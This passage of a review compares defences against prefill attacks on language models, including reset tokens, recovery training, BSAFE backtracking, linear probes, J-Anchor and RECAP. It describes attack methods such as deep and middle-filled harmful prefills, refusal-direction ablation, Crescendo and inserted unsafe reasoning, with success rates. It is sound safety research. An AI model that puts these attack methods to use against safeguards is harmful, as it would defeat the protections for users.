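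| Model | Responses with no reset | Minimum success after a reset, in points | Possible harmful share after a reset (h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning only | 43.3% | 0 | 0–40.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning and DPO | 7.3% | 4.3 | 4.6–12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning only | 33.3% | 0 | 0–37.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning and DPO | 1.1% | 1.5 | 1.5–2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues observed that responses after a reset are almost always safe. That describes Llama well, but for Gemma under a prefill attack, at least one in 22 responses after a reset, and possibly as many as one in eight, were harmful by the researchers' measure.

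Without DPO, the figures are consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the models either reset safely or behaved like the baseline. If nothing harmful followed a reset, 52.4% of Gemma's other responses (22.7 / 43.3) would be harmful, close to the baseline model's 53.3%. Llama fits less closely, at 75.7% against a baseline of 85.6%. For both models, the harmful responses could also be divided differently between those with and without a reset.

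The calculation assumes that A and R describe the same set of responses. This is likely, since the paper reports them side by side for each attack, but the paper doesn't state it explicitly. The calculation also assumes that the judge saw only the text after the reset, which is what a user would receive.

Judging errors could also account for some of the apparent harm. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 20 would produce about 4.6 points of false successes among Gemma's resets, enough to explain all 4.3. Llama Guard 2 apparently labelled the attack results, and it had also filtered the training pairs and chosen the cut points. Any kind of harm it tends to miss would therefore be absent from both the training and the score.

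A provider could remove the problem by returning a fixed refusal after every reset. Then h₁ would be zero and the success rate could not exceed 1 − R, which is 7.3% for Gemma and 1.1% for Llama. But users would lose the useful part of a safe replacement, so the bookshop's customer would get a stock apology with no line about the lighthouse. False alarms would also do more harm, because a reset after safe text would always end in a refusal.

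This analysis doesn't work for corrections in plain words, because no token marks where the model turns back. In the attacks that still succeeded in Qi and colleagues' tests, the model may never have turned back, or it may have refused and then resumed the harmful answer.

### Later defences against short prefills

The 2025 study *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* approached the problem through base-favoured tokens, its term for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and are more numerous in harmful contexts than in harmless ones. The researchers treat them as signs that safety training is incomplete.

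They tested this idea first by lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens during generation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This requires running the base model and the safety-trained model together for every token, so the researchers looked for a way to build the effect into the weights. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher with the scores

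teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base

The method exaggerates whatever safety training had changed. An extra penalty lowered the scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most at each position in harmful answers. The data contained 330 harmful requests with answers and 5,000 mathematics problems, but no recovery examples. The researchers then prefilled an agreeable opening for each of 384 harmful requests, and people judged the responses.

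| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Recovery examples reduced the rate for Llama-2 to 0.8%, which on 384 requests is only one response more than 0.5%. The study does not include this comparison for the newer models, which started out much more vulnerable and remained more vulnerable afterwards. A near-zero rate on Llama-2 is evidently a poor guide to how well a method will work on its successors.

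Before training, Qwen3-8B may sometimes have recognised harm without turning back. Of its 384 responses, 145 included explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful. After training, 231 responses included such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe.

The results are stronger than the theory behind them. Probabilities add up to one, so any model that differs from its base version will have some base-favoured tokens. The training also made these tokens more frequent, because penalising a token further lowers its probability in the trained model. A high count of these tokens is therefore not a reliable sign that safety training is incomplete.

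Other researchers have trained models to refuse while part of the refusal mechanism is disabled. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined this with recovery examples whose harmful openings were 20 to 25 tokens long. At randomly chosen layers and tokens, they removed the refusal direction from the model's internal state:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here h is the model's internal state, and r̂ is a direction of length one associated with refusals. The subtraction removes the part of h that lies along r̂. The model then had to produce the refusal without that part, much as it would during an attack that suppresses the refusal signal. The researchers report that attack success fell by an average of about 95% across four model families and six attacks. That average combines prefills with other attacks.

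Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested how well models learn to reverse without any harmful openings in the training data. They argue that a safety mechanism should still block harm when part of it fails. Their procedure finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds a new direction, removes both, and trains again, continuing for ten rounds in most cases. The training examples are complete refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones.

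Coalson and Hong prefilled five chat models with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. The attack's average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Llama-3-8B accounted for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points because it still gave harmful responses 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The other four models averaged about 6%, and three of them stayed at or below 5.5% at every prefill length.

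Llama-3-8B was also the model on which the method worked best against attacks that change only the prompt. Six such attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. A model can evidently have several independent ways to refuse a request and still use none of them once someone else has written the opening of its response. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

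### Why the results can't be ranked

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the success rate.

| Study | Starting model | Prefill | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | First 5–40 tokens of a harmful answer | GPT-4, top score only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B | Short agreeable opening | Llama Guard 2, apparently |
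| *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* | Four chat models, 7–8 billion parameters | Agreeable opening written for each request | People, top score only |
| Coalson and Hong | Five chat models, 2–14 billion parameters | First 5–25 tokens of an agreeable opening written for each request | A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark |

These choices affect the measured success rate even for undefended models. Attacks on the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 42.1% to 57.0% of the time in Qi and colleagues' tests, but 23.0% of the time in the 2025 study. Within the 2025 study, attacks on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 47.5% of the time with four prefilled tokens and 90.1% with the whole opening. Zhang and colleagues' baselines were trained on only a small amount of safety data, so a developer should not expect the same fall, from 85.0% to 2.6%, on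 a commercial chat model.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. When Xue and colleagues prefilled six tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, keyword matching gave a success rate of 73.1%, while a fine-tuned judge model gave 22.9% for the same attack. That gap is larger than the whole improvement in several of the defence studies.

The newer *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains models directly on prefilled responses, with 23 prefills for each harmful request, and also changes the measure. Its score is the compliance rate on harmful requests with a prefill minus the rate without one. This isolates the effect of the prefill, but a model whose compliance rises from 40% to 50% gets the same score as one whose compliance rises from 0% to 10%.

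Coalson and Hong came close to a direct comparison. They had versions of all five of their models trained on recovery examples and tested these against attacks on the prompt, but they report prefill results only for the undefended models and the ones trained with their own method.

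## Harmful text inserted deep in a response

Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested prefills of up to 40. An attacker who can write the start of a response can place harmful text much deeper in it. A deep prefill supplies several paragraphs of a harmful answer, while middle filling supplies text that begins harmlessly and turns harmful later.

### Why token 500 is a different test

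A deep prefill differs from a short agreeable opening in both the amount of harmful text and its position. The short opening encourages the model to comply but contains no harmful information. A 500-token prefill already contains much of the answer, so the model has to stop partway through a set of instructions, far from the start of the response, where safety training has had little effect.

The amount of harmful text probably matters because models tend to continue the text in front of them. Kwon (2026) studied this tendency with a short prefill in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Models draw on earlier tokens through attention, and Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefill. In a base model, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. The base model had no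 safety training to defeat, so the prefill must have worked there through ordinary continuation. A deep prefill gives the model far more text to continue, although Kwon did not test one.

Kwon also looked at timing in the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a harmfulness signal to the model's internal state during the first half of a window made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens raised the refusal rate to 42%. Adding it at double strength during the second half raised the rate to only 6%. At least over this short span, the model became harder to push into refusing as the response went on.

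Lyu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of position. Their random insertion attack places a short harmful span at a random point in a refusal and lets the model continue. The span could turn the response harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, so a model can fail late in a response without a long harmful answer to continue. They conclude that safety training should cover the whole response, not just a longer opening.

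Their proposed training does this by looking for the insertions that the model handles worst. For a request x, a set of candidate partial responses s and a refusal r, it amounts to two steps:

1. Choose s* as the candidate after which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully.
2. Train the model to lower −log P(r | x, s*), which makes the refusal more probable from that point.

In practice, they choose s* from only a handful of random insertions. They report that this made models more robust to insertions and kept their robustness to ordinary prefills competitive.

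### Refusal rates at increasing depth

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal changes with prefill depth. Well-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four benchmarks. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. To build a prefill of depth d, they took the first d tokens of an answer, with d as high as 2,500. The target model then continued the answer, and they searched its next 50 tokens for refusal keywords.

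On one benchmark, a 25-token prefill cut ordinary chat models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, and its refusal rate fell towards 0–15% with longer prefills.

Refusal rates fell more slowly in models trained on recovery examples, to an average of about 40% at depth 500. Gemma-2-9B refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. The only other model in the study trained on recovery examples was Llama-2-7B. If the 40% is a simple average of the two, Llama-2-7B refused only about a quarter of the time.

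A depth of 500 is five times the longest harmful opening in Qi and colleagues' training data, so what these models learned extends beyond the lengths they saw. But the protection weakens steadily, and an attacker can always write a longer prefill. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe this as an arms race between training depth and attack depth. They suggest that ordinary instruction training works against recovery examples, because it rewards smooth continuation while recovery examples reward an abrupt stop.

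These curves measure safety only roughly because the keyword search can misclassify responses. It would count a model that reversed course after 60 tokens as not refusing, and one that refused and then resumed the harmful answer as safe. A refusal rate of 40% therefore doesn't imply an attack success rate of 60%.

Yang and colleagues applied the recovery-example method to two newer models and measured attack success directly, using a classifier that judged only the text the model added. The ranges below cover three benchmarks.

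| Model | Training | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 54.1–65.2% | 88.0–90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery examples | 0.3–1.0% | 56.0–66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary | 64.2–79.0% | 83.0–91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Recovery examples | 0–0.6% | 4.0–18.2% |

The two trained models look equally safe against short prefills, but deep prefills succeeded more than half the time on Llama and less than a fifth of the time on Qwen. A good score on short prefills is therefore weak evidence of robustness to deep ones. The study does not explain why Qwen was more robust.

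Another training method, Circuit Breakers, kept attack success at or below 4.2% on both models at 500 tokens. Introduced in 2024, it disrupts the model's internal state when the model is about to produce harmful text. Once triggered, the model tends to write gibberish instead of a refusal or correction, so the method is not a form of course reversal.

Later fine-tuning can also undo the protection that recovery examples give. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained their Gemma model on harmless instructions, its refusal rate at depth 100 fell from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own product could therefore remove most of the protection without meaning to.

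### Removing only the harmful passage

In middle filling, the early part of the response may be worth keeping. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google designed BSAFE, a backtracking method, for such cases. It uses a separate control token for each kind of violation, so a provider can make the model more or less sensitive to, say, medical advice without changing its response to racism.

To create training data, the researchers used Gemma 2 27B to write 128,000 question-and-answer pairs. The questions were not obviously harmful, and the answers started well but then became harmful, sometimes more than once. The same model wrote a safe replacement for each harmful passage. The researchers also mixed in general instructions and mathematics problems so that the trained model would not learn to treat every response as needing repair.

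Training on the BSAFE data worsened answers to everyday requests, which the original tests missed because they covered only mathematics. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues compared a BSAFE-trained model with an ordinary chat model on such requests, a judge preferred the BSAFE model's answers only 28.2% of the time. They attributed this to the generic questions and poor answers in the generated data.

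The replacement dataset, BSAFE+, starts with good answers from the model to be trained. Another model inserts a violation at a random point where it fits the surrounding text. The original answer shows exactly where the violation begins and how the response should continue. The win rate against the ordinary model rose to 49.4%, close to parity. The full set contained 300,000 examples.

BSAFE+ also teaches the shorter deletion procedure, in which the model writes a category token and then a "backtrack by X" token, where X is the number of tokens to remove. This saved about 70 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE, in which the model writes out the bad passage again.

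The deleted harmful passage stays in the model's context while the model writes the rest of its answer. If the model has a strong tendency to continue earlier text, it must overcome that tendency after the deletion as well as before.

Let p be the request, a and b the parts of the safe answer before and after the insertion, and v the inserted violation. The paper's formula for supervised fine-tuning is

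L = −log P(category, backtrack by X, b | p, a)

The violation v does not appear to the right of the bar. Taken literally, the formula would teach the model to issue a deletion after harmless text, and the deletion would remove X tokens of that text. The evident intention is

L = −log P(category, backtrack by X, b | p, a, v)

which shows the model the violation without training it to write one. The trained models' nearly unchanged scores on general benchmarks also suggest that the printed version is an error or a shorthand. Anyone reproducing the method from the paper would need to correct it.

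### Rewards for backtracking

BSAFE+ trains a model to backtrack from prepared mistakes. Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF) adds a stage in which the model learns from its own mistakes. A language model critic checks each response for violations and marks where they occur. The response then receives a single reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without backtracking | +1.0 |
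| Wrote a violation and did not backtrack | −1.0 |
| Backtracked when there was no violation | −0.5 |
| Removed a violation and continued safely, coherently and usefully | +1.0 |
| Removed a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

These values determine how suspicious the model should be before it backtracks. Suppose the text so far contains a violation with probability p, and a correction would succeed with probability q. If nothing else goes wrong in the response, the expected rewards are:

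- Backtracking: p × [q − 0.2(1 − q)] − 0.5(1 − p)
- Carrying on: (1 − p) − p

Backtracking has the higher expected reward when p > 1.5 / (2.3 + 1.2q). If corrections always work, the threshold is about 43%, and if they never work, it is about 65%. So a model that cannot yet correct itself well still has a reason to stop when a violation is likely.

Two features of this scheme could cause problems. First, a model that writes something harmful and removes it earns the same reward as one that never wrote it, so the main reward gives the model no incentive to avoid the mistake. The paper mentions a possible extra penalty for repeating violations from the training data, which would only partly address this problem. Second, a model that backtracks and then writes more harmful text loses 0.2, less than the 0.5 penalty for an unnecessary deletion. As with resets, the text after a deletion needs its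 own safety check.

The training algorithm compares several responses to the same request and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It also keeps training on the BSAFE+ examples at a weight of 0.1, which helps the model retain the procedure.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues checked the critic on 100 responses they wrote themselves, and it was right 97.6% to 98.0% of the time, depending on its instructions. They classified 43 of the violations as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low. These add up to 100, so apparently every response contained a violation, and the test would not have shown how often the critic flags harmless text.

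### Results on middle filling

Sel, Li and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 cases of their own, each of which begins with helpful text and then starts a toxic passage. They also ran prefill attacks on the 300 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.0 judged the results and counted an attack as successful if the model added anything harmful, even if it then refused. The paper's results table mislabels these attack success rates as accuracy.

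| Model | Own cases, ordinary chat model | Own cases, BSAFE | HEx-PHI, ordinary chat model | HEx-PHI, BSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 6% | 63.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 9% | 61.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 69% | 7% | 77.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 66% | 7% | 71.3% | 6.0% |

On the researchers' own cases, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to reset had an attack success rate of 45%, only slightly below the ordinary model's 52%. This doesn't show that resetting fails late in a response, because earlier reset training used responses that people had judged unsafe as a whole, while many of these cases involve an ordinary question and a bigoted aside. The paper also gives few details about how the researchers trained the reset model.

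The later study built a larger middle-filling test from LMSYS, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The models tested included Circuit Breakers and a model trained by reinforcement learning with no reward for backtracking.

| Model | Ordinary instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning without backtracking | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71% | 67% | 14% | 4% | 5% |
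| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 72% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 1B | 68% | 61% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3 3B | 77% | 64% | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 61% | 18% | 5% | 3% |

BSAFE+ and RLBF both average 4.6% across the five models, so the reinforcement learning stage made no visible difference against this attack. It did help with ordinary harmful requests, where the model makes its own mistakes. In middle filling, the attacker writes the mistake, a situation the BSAFE+ examples already cover.

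Sel, Keshava and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with a critic that was only 82.0% accurate, and attack success on middle filling stayed between 3% and 7%. They took this as a sign that the method does not depend on an excellent critic. But if reinforcement learning adds nothing against this attack, a worse critic should not change the result.

The test cases also closely resemble the training data. In the first study, the same model apparently wrote both, and both consist of answers that start well and then go wrong. HEx-PHI is more independent because its requests come from elsewhere, although the paper gives few details about the prefills added to them. In the second study, the researchers made training examples by inserting violations into answers to chat requests, and the attack inserts them into answers from a chat dataset in much the same way. The paper doesn't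 say who wrote the attack text or whether it was produced with the same instructions as the training violations.

This familiarity probably favours BSAFE+ and RLBF over Circuit Breakers, which had no comparable practice as far as the paper describes. It can't explain the whole improvement over ordinary models, since the trained models still have to recognise new violations in new answers. But the clearest result is that a model can learn to remove the kind of passage it has practised removing. Many of those passages are mild. For example, the critic's instructions count an answer that assumes a leader is a man as a violation.

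Neither study reports results by the length of the harmful text. A sentence that turns toxic after a helpful paragraph tests the effect of position, but not whether the model can abandon 500 tokens of detailed instructions. The 3–7% for RLBF and the 56–66% for recovery examples on Llama therefore come from different kinds of attack and can't be used to rank the two methods.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

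Some defences try to trigger a model's existing refusal behaviour without further training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues did this by reinserting the assistant header, the special tokens that normally precede a response. Safety training has taught the model to refuse immediately after these tokens. Reinserting them at token 500 recreates the conditions at the start of a response, except that the harmful text is now in the model's context.

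Their rethinking method pauses generation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the header to a temporary copy of the response. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original response continues. A version adapted to Anthropic's API restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth tested.

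The other version reads the model's internal state and needs no extra text. After inserting the header, it takes the state h at one of the header tokens and computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled responses. This kind of simple classifier is called a linear probe. Running it takes about as long as generating one token, around 25 milliseconds, whereas a separate safety model can take nearly half a second to process a 10,000-token response.

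At a depth of 500 tokens on Gemma-2-9B, rethinking produced refusals 79.2% to 93.6% of the time, and the probe caught 99.7% to 100% of the attacks. Its detection rate stayed near 100% at 2,500 tokens. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model, apparently the one that also wrote the attack prefills. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harmful content.

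Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that style is not the main explanation. When they generated 500-token prefills with a different model, the original probe for Llama-3.1-8B still kept attack success at or below 0.3%.

Their own defence, J-Anchor, restores the fading refusal signal. It uses the standardised scores from just before the response begins to set a target for each refusal direction i:

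targetᵢ = ρ × max(refusal scoreᵢ, harmfulness score)

If a refusal score falls below its target during the prefill, J-Anchor adds enough of the corresponding direction to make up the difference. While the model writes, J-Anchor makes this correction only when the score is also below its level before the attack. The constant ρ sets the strength of the correction and is 2 or 3, depending on the model.

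Both stages of correction contribute to the defense. On Qwen3.5-4B, correcting only during a 500-token prefill left attack success at 7.0–18.2%, and correcting only afterwards left it at 1.0–4.8%. With both, the rate was at most 1.0%. A correction that began after 500 harmful tokens still stopped most attacks, which qualifies Kwon's finding about timing. However, Kwon added a single signal to a much smaller model, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

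The next table compares the defences Yang and colleagues tested. It shows attack success on three benchmarks with 500-token prefills, and over-refusal, which is the share of requests refused on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Two different judges assessed the refusals.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal, WildGuard | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
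|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 88.0–90.4% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rethinking | 3.0–14.5% | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0–0.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | J-Anchor | 0–2.5% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 90.6–94.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Rethinking | 0.3–3.1% | 37.6% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Probe | 6.9–8.9% | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | J-Anchor | 0% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
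| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 83.0–91.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Rethinking | 0% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 1.0–5.0% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | J-Anchor | 0–1.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 81.8–90.7% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rethinking | 5.0–32.7% | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0–2.5% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | J-Anchor | 1.0–11.5% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

All three defences stop most deep prefills, and the best one varies by model. Their effect on harmless requests is much less certain, because the results depend on which model is used to label refusals. With WildGuard, a safety classifier, J-Anchor appears to cause far fewer refusals than the probe on three of the four models. The probe appears to cause slightly fewer than J-Anchor on all four when the labels come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model.

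Zhang, Estornell and colleagues had reported much lower over-refusal on XSTest with Gemma-2-9B, at 6.2% for rethinking and 0.4% for the probe. The ordinary model refused 14.0% of the same questions. The rates for the defences can be lower than the ordinary model's because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues counted only the alarms raised by the added check, not the model's own refusals. Yang and colleagues counted refusals in the final responses.

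They also checked rethinking's responses for a broader set of refusal words on harmless requests than on harmful ones, which would tend to raise its over-refusal. No ready-made probe existed for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so they trained new ones with the published code. These probes may have been worse than the original Llama probe, since they lowered accuracy on 100 school-level math problems from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5 and to 85% for Gemma 4, while the Llama probe caused no loss.

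J-Anchor avoids most interference of this kind by staying off unless the request looks risky before the response begins. Without this gate, Qwen3.5's accuracy on harder mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. But the gate can miss a harmful request. Yang and colleagues combined 500-token prefills with Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. The gate turned J-Anchor on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of these ended in a harmful response. J-Anchor stayed off in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful response.

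## Unsafe text inserted into a model's reasoning

If an attacker prefills a model's reasoning with unsafe text, the model can still reconsider before it answers. But it may write more harmful text in its reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. Studies differ on whether such a response counts as a failure, and this choice can greatly change the results.

### Harm in the reasoning and harm in the answer

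Suppose the bookshop's assistant reasons before it replies. It writes in its reasoning that the keeper's sister is the murderer, then applies the rule and tells the customer only about the lighthouse. The ending stays secret if the shop hides the reasoning, but not if the shop displays it or the customer runs the model at home.

Imagine an attack that produces 100 responses of three kinds.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Number of responses |
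|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 20 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 60 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 20 |

The attack success rate is 20% if the judge reads only the final answer and 80% if it reads everything the model wrote. Training that made every final answer a refusal would cut the first rate to zero but could leave the second at 80%.

Struppek and colleagues count harmful text whether it appears in the reasoning or the final answer. They found that harmful reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code, even when a refusal followed. Studies that train models to recover from unsafe text mostly judge only the final answer.

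Mixed responses also occur without any prefill. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately in 5,000 responses. In one example, Qwen3-8B refused to help someone get round a drug test, but only after describing ways to do it in its reasoning. Overall, 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers were unsafe. Those totals are weak evidence about ordinary models, because two of the four models that generated the responses had been modified to stop refusing.

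Reasoning is also harder to judge than final answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 safety classifiers and scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. Qwen3Guard 8B, one of the two judges in Struppek and colleagues' survey, scored 83.6% on final answers and 75.7% on reasoning. WildGuard scored 69.9% and 59.6%. The best classifier scored only about two points lower on reasoning.

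Letting a model reason doesn't by itself protect it from giving harmful answers. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using 2,000 harmful requests and no prefill. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. Struppek and colleagues found a much larger rise for DeepSeek-R1, but this may be partly because switching reasoning on also gave the judges more text in which to find harm.

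### Continuing another model's reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models follow reasoning they didn't write. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request, put them at the start of another model's reasoning, and let the second model finish. The test used the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged only the final answers. Five of the six models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, a process called distillation.

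The table shows the share of final answers judged safe.

| Model | No prefill | Reasoning from distilled Qwen 1.5B | Reasoning from distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
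| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.3% |

The 1.5B and 32B models were each also given their own reasoning, which serves as a control. Their scores changed by only 0.7 and 2.2 points, so the content of the inserted reasoning mattered more than the insertion itself. The 32B model was the safest of the distilled models without a prefill, but its score fell the most when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B became less safe with either prefill, presumably because even the 32B model's reasoning was less cautious than its own.

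Peng and colleagues report that safety fell by 36.4% with the weaker model's reasoning and rose by 91.7% with the stronger model's. Each figure is the average relative change across the four other distilled models. In percentage points, the average fall was 21.3 and the average rise 19.9. The 91.7% figure is so high mainly because the smallest model's score more than tripled from a very low base.

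The same thing happened in mathematics. On a set of 500 problems, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning, and the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued the 32B model's reasoning. Models apparently tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given, which fits Kwon's finding that a prefill can work through ordinary continuation.

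### How RECAP trains recovery

RECAP, a method Peng and colleagues developed at Meta, inserts bad reasoning into a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for overcoming it. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Prepare unsafe reasoning for harmful requests.** Distilled Qwen 7B writes five pieces of reasoning for each request. A safety classifier picks an unsafe one, or the one it considers least likely to be safe, and the researchers keep the first 500 words.
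2. **Prepare over-cautious reasoning for benign requests.** The researchers fine-tune another copy of the same model on refusals until it refuses harmless requests too, then collect its reasoning.
3. **Insert the reasoning.** Half of the safety-related training requests come with a prefill, and the other half come without one.
4. **Let the model continue.** It writes 16 continuations for each request, each containing the rest of the reasoning and a final answer.
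5. **Reward the final answer and update the model.** A safe answer to a harmful request scores well, and so does a helpful answer to a benign one. Only the tokens after the prefill contribute to the update.

The over-cautious prefills keep the model from learning to refuse everything. If every prefill were unsafe and every good answer were a refusal, the model could easily earn the reward by always refusing.

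The update compares continuations of the same request. If continuation i earns a reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Leaving aside a limit on the size of each change, training increases the average of

ρᵢ,ₜ × Aᵢ, for t > ℓ

Here t is a token's position, ℓ is the length of the prefill, and ρᵢ,ₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training makes tokens in above-average continuations more likely and the rest less likely. As with recovery examples, the model receives the unsafe text as input but is not trained to write it.

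Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe answer, and 4 of the 16 continuations recover. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training reinforces each recovery more strongly when recoveries are rarer. But if none of the 16 recovers, the method discards the request because there is no success to learn from. A model that recovers 5% of the time has only a 56% chance of recovering at least once in 16 tries.

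The main version of RECAP partly avoids this problem by using the safety classifier's continuous score, so one bad answer can score higher than another. Distilled Llama 8B gave safe answers to 98.7% of requests with prefilled reasoning when trained with continuous scores, and to 96.5% when trained with yes-or-no rewards.

Recovery examples train the model on specific wording for reversing course, whereas RECAP lets it develop its own way of doing so. However, RECAP's reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model that writes several hundred more words of harmful reasoning before refusing can receive as much reward as one that stops immediately.

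### Results with prefilled reasoning

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 benign requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems never had a prefill. The comparison models were trained on the same data with ordinary fine-tuning or ordinary reinforcement learning. The table again shows the share of final answers judged safe on StrongREJECT.

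| Training | Llama 8B, no prefill | Llama 8B, prefill | Qwen 14B, no prefill | Qwen 14B, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.0% | 68.7% | 49.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.5% | 85.4% | 59.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning look almost equally good without a prefill. When a prefill was used, about a fifth of answers were unsafe after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with less than 2% after RECAP. RECAP also improved results on jailbreaks that involve no prefill.

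The 1.5B model wrote the test reasoning, and the 7B model wrote the training reasoning. The two models are closely related, but training Qwen3-4B on reasoning written by a Llama model worked just as well, with 99.7% of its answers judged safe. The test prefills were apparently the same 200-word openings as in the first experiment, so they were shorter than the 500-word prefills used in training.

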